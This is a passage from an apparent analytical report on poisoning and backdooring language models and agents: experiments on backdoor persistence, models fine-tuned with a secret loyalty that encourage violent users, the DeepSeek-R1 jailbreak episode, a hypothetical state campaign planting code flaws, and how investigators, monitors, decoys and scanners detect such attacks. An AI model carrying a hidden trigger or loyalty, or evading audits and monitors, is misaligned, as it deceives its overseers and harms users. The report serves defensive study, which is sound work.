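The 92.7% figure may overstate the attack's reliability, because it requires only one success in repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of just under 8% per attempt would produce it. Hu and colleagues defend counting this way because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figure is also for a trigger that could arise in the victim's own work. It was 10.5% for an unusual string that the attacker would have to put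 in front of the agent.

The attack also needed far more poison than Souly's. It used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), almost 240 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 500,000 tokens, the largest agent still sometimes obeyed the trigger, but the main result is not evidence that a few hundred web pages would reliably hijack an agent. The agents were also weak, producing exactly the expected command in only about 12% of ordinary tests.

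Experiments that planted the backdoor in fine-tuning have had mixed results on whether it survives later clean training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), after clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a plain backdoor in a programming agent still worked in 44% of tests on a model with 7 billion parameters and 55% on one with 3 billion. A version designed to last worked in 81% and 74% of tests, respectively. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training switched off a backdoor in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, although such a backdoor had worked more than 90% of the time before that training. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell whether a backdoor in its own model has survived, though methods that examine a model's internal workings may help.

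It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, who found that larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. However, the plain backdoor in the programming agents lasted better in the smaller model. These later experiments used small models and did not repeat Bowen's, but they suggest that a developer should not count on size for protection.

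### What the Basilisk Venom episode showed

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening in the wild. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who they say backdoored DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. The original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), supports a weaker claim.

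Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. In January 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions in response to a prompt that mentioned Pliny and this work, even without internet access. Figueroa concluded that R1 must have trained on the collection and called the episode a real-world case of data poisoning.

That is an inference from the model's answers. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator show no training data and do not say how often the prompt worked. R1 could have learned about Pliny from other web pages and followed the prompt on that basis, or it might have complied with similar prompts whatever name they used. Trying the same prompt with an invented name would have helped separate these explanations, but the account includes no such test.

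Even if R1 did learn from the collection, this does not show that anyone planted it for that purpose. A public list of jailbreaks is useful to people who want to jailbreak models, and developers may collect it along with everything else on the site. In July 2024, participants in an online discussion speculated about planting such text and guessed that it would take about six months to affect a model. Figueroa treats the timing as confirmation, but the account does not show that Pliny was carrying out the idea. The episode is best described as an observed weakness in a real product, with an unproven cause and no state involvement.

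Banerjee and Aarne do not cite any state that has poisoned a model's training data, and no one has shown that the Pravda network's pages changed a model's weights.

### From biased answers to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne rank forms of subversion from political bias, the mildest, through backdoors to secret loyalty. Even bias can be hard to remove, because a developer cannot readily trace it to particular documents among trillions of tokens. Their hypothetical example of a backdoor is a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking, then fails to attack. A model with a secret loyalty would instead decide for itself when and how to help the party it served.

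They think the same kind of poisoning might produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. They are unsure whether text on the public web could instil a loyalty at all, because an outsider has little control over what the model learns from it.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses a broader definition that covers any model that someone has intentionally made to advance a particular party's interests without disclosing this. The loyalty may be active all the time or only under a narrow condition, and the model may take one fixed action or choose its own actions. A loyalty that triggers one fixed action under a narrow condition is hard to distinguish from a backdoor. The agenda's nearest example from a deployed product is Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. Its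 developer, xAI, called this unintended. If that is true, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty under the agenda's definition, which requires intent.

Much of the concern about secret loyalties comes from work on coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, list hard-to-detect loyalties among the ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) explains how a single poisoned model could have such a large effect. If AI systems did most AI research, a secretly loyal one could tamper with its successors' training so that they inherited its loyalty.

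Forethought, a research organisation, expects that such an attack could become catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. It suspects that companies do not reliably prevent someone from replacing a deployed model. An intruder who could do that would have little need to poison training data, since they could train a disloyal copy elsewhere and swap it in.

Banerjee lists other conditions for the attack to succeed. The training must produce the intended loyalty without side effects. In his example, an attacker trains a model to favour North Korea's view of sanctions but ends up with one that favours authoritarian governments in general, which testers would notice sooner. But he finds little evidence so far that such side effects would stop an attacker. The model must also hide its loyalty from its developer and have the ability and access to act on it in ways that help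 the attacker.

He still thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than bad aims that models develop by accident, partly because few parties are worth testing for. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and company leaders. Models from different companies are also unlikely to share a loyalty, so a government could have them check one another's work. Banerjee thinks this advantage may not last, because he expects one company to pull so far ahead that other companies' models couldn't properly check its models' work.

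### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models behaved normally unless a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit a particular politician. In that case the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. This happened in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. The rate was nearly the same at all three sizes, so the experiment gave no sign that larger models were easier to poison.

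The secret loyalty took much more training than a backdoor. With the same method, a backdoor that tied a fixed phrase to a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. This is some reason to doubt that a few hundred web pages could produce a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger supplied the fine-tuning data themselves, as an insider would, so they did not test whether web pages could do it.

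They then tried to discover the loyalty by questioning the models without looking inside them. Five techniques found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no technique revealed the loyalty in more than 17% of answers on any of the three models. Knowing the condition that activated the loyalty, but not the politician, did not help. Forethought had suggested a few months earlier that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. That may still be true of a loyalty that is always active, because an auditor would have many more chances to see it.

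The audits were small, with 30 answers for each technique. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had not been trained to be loyal still gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An investigator who got such an answer from a suspect model would therefore need to put the same questions to a clean model before concluding anything.

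Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random samples from each training set. When one sample in eight was poisoned, five of the seven it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three it rated most suspicious was. But in an attack like the one Souly and colleagues tested, a sample of 100 would have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned document, assuming the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. The developer would have to examine all the data, and some poison might still get through. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a model that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to remove the poisoned samples.

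### Testing the 2028 scenario

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials at an AI company and study how it filters its training data. They publish poisoned code that the company collects as training data, and its next coding model leaves subtle flaws in software that it recognises as American. Banks and defence contractors use the model for months before China exploits the flaws in a coordinated attack. The discovery that the model was responsible forces the United States to rewrite much of its software.

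The break-in is plausible because attackers often steal programmers' credentials. Outsiders can also tamper with public training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset used to train language models. The 0.27% is more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used, but it is an upper limit and would require poisoning Wikipedia on an enormous scale.

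The least tested part of the scenario is whether poisoned code would get past the company's filters. Souly, Hu and their colleagues put poisoned documents straight into the training data, so their success rates apply only to poison that has already got through. The operatives in the scenario study the filters first, but the company might change them before the next model, and the operatives would then have to guess what the new filters catch.

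The work of Hu and colleagues gives the scenario its best evidence that planted behaviour can survive later training. But their agent only had to issue one kind of command, whereas the scenario's model must recognise a context and write a different exploitable flaw to suit each program. The models in *Sleeper Agents* did write insecure code under a chosen condition, but their pre-training data did not cause this. None of these experiments planted such flexible behaviour through pre-training and showed that it survived later training.

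Suppose the operatives had an independent 50% chance of success at each of four steps: gaining access, getting past filtering, making the effect survive later training, and keeping it secret. The whole plan would then work one time in 16. An intelligence service might accept those odds, because publishing text costs little and it could try again with the next model.

The idea that nobody would notice for nine months is more believable than it first seems. DeepSeek-R1 had been available for anyone to download and test for months before CrowdStrike reported that it wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive words. The flaw was probably an accident of training, and an attacker who wanted to avoid notice could be more careful. Automatic monitors might not help if the attacker had tampered with them too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a finding by Bowers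 and colleagues that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a smaller model that screens for dangerous material.

Hiding the flaws would also make them harder to use. If they were as rare and varied as ordinary mistakes, the operatives would have to search American software for them much as they search for ordinary flaws now. They could make the search easier by having the model repeat a few kinds of flaw they knew how to recognise, but a company that found several of these in its own code could then look for a common source.

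## Finding a compromised agent and tracing who did it

When an agent starts behaving oddly, nobody can tell from the behaviour alone whether someone poisoned the model's training or edited a text file. An investigator would normally start with the agent's files, memory and packages, because they are far easier to examine than model weights.

### Examining one suspected agent

Suppose a ministry's purchasing agent starts recommending a supplier that nobody in the office knows. The investigator first copies the agent's files, memory and logs, because cleaning up before then would destroy evidence. She then compares the instruction files and settings with signed copies. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a file, and it stops matching if the file changes. The comparison would reveal a new line in an instruction file or a new address for the provider.

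The comparison would not reveal a bad line that was already in the file when someone signed it. An instruction in plain language can look like routine office policy, and the signer may have only skimmed the file. The comparison also misses files that nobody signed. The malicious AGENTS.md that Forever Security found was in a Downloads folder, so the investigator needs a list of every instruction file the agent loaded. She can't check the provider's system prompt without the provider's help.

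Next she traces each memory record to its source. If the agent did not save the source with the record, she can look in the logs for the session in which the record first appeared and read what the agent had seen just before. If the agent wrote a favourable note about the supplier after reading the supplier's website, she needs the text as the agent received it, because the page may have changed since, and a person who opens it in a browser would not see hidden text of the kind Forcepoint used. Tracing is harder when the agent has merged several sources into one note or copied the note from another agent. Even a clear source may not reveal the motive, since a marketing department could have written the same sentence to promote the supplier as a spy would to manipulate the agent.

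She also lists the packages installed shortly before the trouble began, along with their dependencies, which is where PromptMink hid its malware. She should inspect the installed files, because the public source code may be clean when the package is not, as with LiteLLM. A list of current packages will miss one that planted an SSH key and then removed itself, so she also needs to check the machine's login keys and startup files. If the attackers waited several months before using their access, the package may have been installed before the period she is searching.

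The tool-call log shows what the agent did, and the network log shows where data went. A connection to an unfamiliar server is easy to notice, but the destination doesn't look suspicious when data is stolen through the provider's normal address, as in Darktrace's test. The size and timing of the traffic might still reveal the theft, since a purchasing agent rarely needs to upload a gigabyte at night.

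Each tool call can also look innocent on its own. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), Jason Van der Schyff of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says that the intruders who used Claude Code in September 2025 apparently split their work into small, harmless-looking requests. He thinks this denied the model the context it needed to recognise their purpose, and it could mislead a human reviewer in the same way. Investigators therefore have to read whole sessions and need logs that the agent cannot edit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging for AI developers, and the same precaution makes sense for a ministry.

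Finally, she sets up a clean copy of the agent, gives it the same tasks, and adds the old parts back one at a time. If it recommends the supplier only when it has the old memory, the memory is the likely cause. If it still recommends the supplier with an empty memory and fresh files, the cause may be a web page it reads each time, the provider's system prompt, or the model itself, which needs separate tests.

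This is probably the most informative step, but a good result can be misleading. If the agent made the recommendation in only one task in ten, she would still have about a 35% chance of not seeing it in ten trials if nothing had changed. She would need 29 trials to bring that below 5%. A behaviour that depends on a trigger may never appear in her tests. The "known" state may be a backup that already contains the false record. The provider may also have updated the model in the meantime, which could stop the behaviour even if her repairs had no effect.

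### Alarms and decoys

A large organisation can't examine every agent this closely, so it relies on automatic monitoring to pick out suspicious sessions. This is difficult mainly because compromised sessions are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is compromised, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of normal sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it would catch nine of the ten compromised ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If it flagged only 0.01% of normal sessions, almost half the alarms would be real.

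Published experiments are a poor guide to the rates a ministry should expect. Baek and colleagues found that researchers in the studies they reviewed measured success in different ways, did little testing of defences against attackers who adapt, and kept incomplete records of what was happening inside the agent. Xu and colleagues' Harm Score caught most of the risky changes to an agent's memory but also raised many false alarms, and it was not meant to distinguish an attacker's changes from a careless user's.

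For malicious packages, the speed of detection matters as much as the detection rate, because attackers can quickly replace whatever a library removes, as PromptMink's makers did. Some attackers now automate this response. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation it labels GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A scanner that catches nearly all of last month's malware may therefore miss much more of the malware that replaces it.

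Decoys avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on recognising the malware. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real use, so any contact with it is suspicious. According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), honeypots produce almost no false alarms. The simplest kind is a canary token, such as a fake password that alerts its owner when someone tries it. The software company Grafana Labs discovered a supply-chain attack this way when an intruder tested stolen cloud credentials that included a decoy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that canary tokens cost about $50 to set up and $1,200 a year to run. A complete decoy computer on which defenders can watch an intruder costs at least $67,000 to set up and $61,000 a year to run.

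Their proposals are mainly about agents that attackers operate, but a decoy could also catch a hijacked one. An agent that had obeyed an instruction to collect passwords would probably take the fake one too. An alarm that goes off when someone uses the fake password would probably be much more reliable than one that goes off when an agent opens the file containing it, because agents read many files during legitimate work. Neither alarm would catch the ministry's purchasing agent, because it can recommend a bad supplier without touching anything forbidden.

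The best evidence that decoys work comes from tests on people. In the Tularosa study, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, 130 professional security testers attacked a network that contained decoys, and 52% of their commands went to the decoys. Testers who had merely heard that there might be decoys were slower and made less progress. An AI agent might not become cautious in the same way. However, defenders can hide instructions in a decoy to manipulate an attacking agent. It is unclear whether this will keep working on more capable agents.

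Restricting what an agent can do limits the harm from undetected attacks. It is also the part of current official advice that applies most directly to agents. ExecutiveGov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era* summarises a joint statement in which the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advise organisations to remove unnecessary access and outside connections, strengthen identity checks, patch faster and rehearse their response to incidents. For the purchasing agent, this could mean having its own login, with no access to personnel files and no right to install packages. The advice is for computer systems in general, and none of the measures ExecutiveGov lists deals with instruction files or an agent's memory.

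### Who holds the evidence

The ministry's investigator sees only part of what happened. Other organisations hold evidence she would need to find other victims or identify the attacker.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Files, memory, tool calls and its own network traffic | Other victims; the provider's internal records |
| Package libraries | Who uploaded a package, when and from which account | What the package did on a victim's machine |
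| AI companies | Prompts, replies and the credentials behind each request | Files that never enter a prompt; work done with other companies' models |
| Security companies | Malware and alerts from many customers | Organisations that are not customers |
| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted messages and human sources abroad | Private companies' logs, unless the companies share them |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers already divide their work among several models and services, so any one company may see too little of it to recognise an attack. They propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry a permanent identifier that others can verify. This would help an investigator establish which agent made a request. But a hijacked agent would still carry a valid identifier, so the investigator would also have to work out whose instructions it was following.

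AI companies can see a lot when an attacker uses their service directly. In the GTG-20006 case, Anthropic could identify more than 20 target organisations from the operators' planning and attacks. A hijacked agent is harder for the company to recognise because its requests come from a legitimate customer's account. In another case that Anthropic describes, criminals spent about three weeks using an AI key stolen from one organisation to attack others. The key's owner could tell more easily than Anthropic which requests were its own, but only if it checked its usage.

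There is already some evidence that criminals attack agents as well as run them. Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw and LiteLLM installations among the methods opportunistic attackers use. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention the s1ngularity attack of September 2025, in which intruders hijacked their targets' agents to manage data theft. Neither source links this activity to a state.

An investigator who asks an AI company for records also has to trust that nobody has tampered with them. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale written by the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen,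 a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that this level was well below what they would need to defend against a state like China.

Anthropic replied that Rand had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that it says little in public about its security to avoid helping attackers, according to Khaleej Times. This is a reasonable objection to an exact rating, but it does little to rebut the general conclusion, which Anthropic had already largely accepted. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that in an August risk report the company called its security measures insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic also said that no leading AI developer had reached the level required.

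The Rand scale measures how well a company protects its model weights from theft. It does not measure whether someone could alter a customer's agent or the company's logs, so its ratings are only indirect evidence about either. But an intruder who could copy the weights might well be able to reach other things in the company's systems.

### From clues to a culprit

Investigators usually combine several kinds of clue to identify an attacker. They look at the servers, domains and accounts the attacker used, and at the code, which may share functions or mistakes with earlier malware. The choice of targets suggests who would want the results, and the hours of activity may match a working day in a particular country. All of these clues can mislead. Criminals rent the same servers as spies, and anyone can reuse published code or work at night.

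Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 combines several such clues. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz". The targets were mostly Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and companies that make drones and drone parts. The methods resembled those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This agreement is strong support only if the earlier investigators relied on different evidence from Anthropic's.

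A long list of overlaps, like the one connecting PromptMink with Famous Chollima, can be weaker evidence than it looks if many of the overlaps have the same origin. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 10% chance that a certain group is responsible, then finds two clues, each four times as likely if the group did it as if someone else did. If the clues are independent, the probability rises to 64%. If the second clue merely follows from the first, as when two suspicious domains turn out to share one rented server, the probability rises only to about 31%.

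Skill used to be another clue, because few groups other than states could run a complex operation against many victims. AI has made it much less useful, and an investigator can no longer argue with much confidence that only a state could have managed a particular attack. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The stage at which they used AI was a better guide to how dangerous they were, since the more dangerous attackers tended to use it for difficult work inside a network they had already entered.

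Attackers still make ordinary mistakes, and these can help an investigator more than any analysis of style. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who ran an elaborate system for harvesting passwords but exposed the address of one of his servers and several of the tokens that controlled his Telegram bots.

An attack in plain language gives the attacker fewer chances to make such mistakes. A compiled program may contain its build time, functions from older malware, or signs of a programmer's habits. A sentence in a memory file has none of these, and a language model can write it in fluent English for an attacker who doesn't speak the language. If the sentence makes the agent fetch a package or send data to a server, the investigator can trace the package or server, as Forever did with the file in the Downloads folder. If it only makes the agent favour one supplier, she may have little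 evidence beyond who benefits, and a competitor could have planted the sentence to discredit the supplier. Poisoned training data can be even harder to trace because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, it may leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system.

Outsiders often cannot check the findings. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Anthropic did not reveal how it detected the September 2025 intrusion or attributed it to China. A company may have good reasons for withholding this, such as keeping the attackers from learning what gave them away. But readers must then rely on the company's reputation until someone with separate evidence reaches the same conclusion.

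### Plans for sharing evidence

An odd sentence in the memory of one ministry's agent may mean little, but it would mean much more if five other ministries had found the same sentence that month. In many industries, companies share such warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI security threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first devoted to a technology instead of an industry.

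In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center seems not to have launched by early December.

Banerjee and Aarne support such a centre because it would let AI developers and national security agencies share what they know about threats. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also see value in it but expect problems. Companies may not want to hand a government the chat logs and records of a model's reasoning that would be most useful for detecting an attack. The centre's funding could be uncertain, and an American body would see little of an attack whose victims were mostly elsewhere. Mittelsteadt and colleagues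 would prefer an international exchange among AI companies, cloud providers and governments.

Several other schemes cover parts of the same ground:

- CISA (2025) published a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, and what the agency will do with the information.
- Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July 2026, coordinates the repair of software flaws that AI models are discovering in large numbers. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes its purpose as preventing companies from wasting effort on the same flaws, which would not help much with a poisoned memory.
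- An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, in August 2026. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange could then publish tests and detection rules for everyone.

SAFE is probably the closest to what the ministry's investigator needs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says existing systems for reporting software flaws do not suit agents, whose failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes them now. But SAFE was still a draft when its backers announced it, and would depend on companies choosing to take part.

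A company's lawyers may advise against disclosing that its agent leaked customers' data, because others might use the admission against the company. A 2015 US law meant to encourage the sharing of cybersecurity information was close to expiring in November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). A new federal forum for infrastructure companies also lacks the liability protection that its predecessor gave members, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

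The White House's AI task force has discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. A company with a hijacked agent might not realise that it was meant to report that too. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reports that CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and that experts think the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without it. Job cuts have depleted CISA, which has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years.

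### What public silence shows

Nobody has publicly attributed a memory-poisoning campaign, or the poisoning of a foreign model's training data, to a state. This is some evidence that no state has done either, and the more likely such an attack would have been to become public, the stronger that evidence is.

Suppose an analyst thought it 50% likely that a state had run a particular campaign, and that such a campaign would have had a 40% chance of becoming public by now. Out of 100 such cases, 50 would involve a campaign, and 20 of those would have become public. If nothing has become public, the analyst can rule out those 20, which leaves 30 cases with a hidden campaign and 50 with none. The estimate falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. It would fall to about 9% if the chance of exposure were 90%, and to about 47% if it were 10%.

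For attacks on agents, the chance of exposure is probably towards the lower end. Someone has to notice the odd behaviour, recognise it as an attack and then decide to publish. If each step had an even chance, only one campaign in eight would become public, and an analyst who heard of none would lower their estimate only from 50% to about 47%. The three steps also take time, as they did with Stuxnet and fast16. If a campaign had a 10% chance of exposure each year, the estimate would fall to 47% after one year of silence and 26% after ten. Agents with long-term memories have been in wide use for far less than ten years.

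The lack of public cases is much better evidence against a large number of campaigns than against a small number. If states had run ten, each with a 40% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten had stayed hidden would be only about 0.6%. This assumes that the discoveries are independent. The chance would be higher if all ten used a method that existing tools could not detect.

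## Detecting slow change and hidden triggers in a model

The ministry's investigator had a lead because someone noticed the agent recommending an unknown supplier. A slow campaign may never prompt a complaint, since no single day's behaviour looks odd. To detect such a campaign, a ministry has to measure its agent's behaviour regularly and compare the results with an earlier record.

### A fixed baseline and a running sum

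Suppose a ministry gives its coding agent the same kind of test every Friday, with an alarm that sounds if the error rate is more than one percentage point above the previous week's. An attacker who raises the rate by 0.2 points a week never sets off the alarm, yet after a year the rate is 10.4 points higher. The test fails because it compares each week's behaviour only with the previous week's, which the attacker has already altered.

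Comparing every week with the same fixed baseline is better. The gap would then pass one point in the sixth week. But the attacker could stop at 0.8 points, and this alarm would stay silent too. A cumulative sum, which engineers have long used to monitor factory processes, can catch a small shift that lasts:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of percentage points by which the error rate in week t exceeds the baseline, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero. Each week the monitor adds x and subtracts k, and if the result is negative it resets the sum to zero, so that a run of good weeks cannot offset later bad ones. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, h. In this example the baseline is 2%, k is 0.4 and h is 2:

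| Week | Error rate (%) | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The rate never rises by a full point in a week and never reaches a full point above the baseline, so neither simpler alarm would sound, but the sum passes 2 in week nine.

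A common rule is to set k at half the smallest lasting shift worth catching, so 0.4 suits a shift of 0.8. The right value of h depends on how many tasks the ministry runs. With 1,000 tasks a week, an agent whose true error rate stayed at 2% would usually score between 1.1% and 2.9%, so no single week in the table is enough to show that the rate has changed. The sum would still hardly ever exceed 2 by chance, but with only 200 tasks a week it would do so about twice a year. An attacker who knew these settings could keep the shift to 0.2 points and probably go unnoticed for years, even with 1,000 tasks a week.

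Small differences take many trials to detect. Telling a 3% error rate from a 2% one takes about 3,800 trials of each version, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Telling 2.5% from 2% takes about 13,800. By the same formula, CrowdStrike would have needed about 410 answers per wording, instead of 250, to reliably detect a gap as large as the one it reported for DeepSeek-R1.

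An average can also hide a change that affects only one topic. If the error rate rises by ten points on one topic in a hundred, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 points. The ministry could keep a separate sum for each topic that a foreign state might care about, but each would need enough trials of its own, and more sums mean more false alarms.

The scoring also has to stay the same. If a language model marks the answers and its developer updates it, the agent's error rate may appear to change when only the marking has. A tester can avoid this by saving the original answers and having the updated marking model mark them again.

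### Separating an attack from ordinary change

A real shift can have many innocent causes. Users may start asking harder questions, the provider may release a new model, or the agent may pick up bad habits from ordinary chats. Putting the fixed questions both to the working agent and to a clean copy, with an empty memory and fresh files, narrows down where the change began:

| Where the change began | Clean copy, fixed questions | Working agent, fixed questions | Everyday results |
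|---|---|---|---|
| What users ask | Steady | Steady | Change |
| The agent's memory or files | Steady | Change | Change |
| The provider's model or system prompt | Change | Change | Change |

If the agent searches the web, the tester should run the questions with and without search, because new pages can change even a clean copy's answers.

The timing of a change also helps identify its cause. A sudden change in behaviour on the day of an announced update probably comes from the update. A steady change with no announced update suggests the cause is the agent's memory or the pages it reads, though a series of small, unannounced updates would look much the same.

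None of this establishes intent, since a poisoned update and a careless one fall in the same row of the table. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep a cryptographically signed record of each saved version of a model, including its data sources and test results, and regularly check that the model they are serving matches an approved version. A mismatch would suggest tampering or a serious mistake. The check can rule out a swapped model but not poisoned training data, because the developer would have approved the poisoned version. It is also much harder during training, when the weights change constantly, leaving no stable copy to compare them with.

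The direction of a change may be the best remaining clue. Ordinary updates tend to make a model better at some things and worse at others with no political pattern, so a series of shifts that all favour one government deserves a closer look. But DeepSeek-R1's weaker code also followed a political pattern, probably by accident.

### Why random tests miss a trigger

A backdoor can leave all these measurements unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a poisoned model that agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests if a certain phrase comes first. Without the phrase, the model answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before it was poisoned.

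If one test prompt in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, and would then have to notice one bad answer among three million.

Attackers can make accidental discovery even less likely. *Lethe* (2025) describes a backdoor that stays inactive unless several triggers appear in different parts of the prompt. If two triggers each appeared independently in one prompt in a thousand, both would appear in one in a million. A trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing, which leaves no fixed phrase to search for.

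### Microsoft's scanner

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to work out the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or what the backdoor does.

Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings, and some of the output closely resembles the poisoned examples. The scanner then looks for recurring strings in the output and treats pieces of them as possible triggers.

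The scanner ranks these candidates by three signs. In a backdoored model, the trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from the usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the processing of the rest, so that the model handles the trigger's words almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

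The new scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply (87.8%), and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Two rival detectors did worse in the same tests, though one assumes a fixed reply and the other needs to know the bad behaviour in advance. The new scanner's developers also ran the comparison themselves, and the rivals' original papers had reported higher rates.

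These results are only limited evidence that the scanner can detect unfamiliar backdoors. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and reply, so the 87.8% figure measures how well the scanner works across different models and training methods. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have a roughly 5% chance of clearing all 13. The researchers also assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, so they did not test the kind that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training.

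Backdoor triggers are often "fuzzy", meaning a partial or altered version still works, so a scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token picked at random from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time on average, though some tokens mattered much more than others. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

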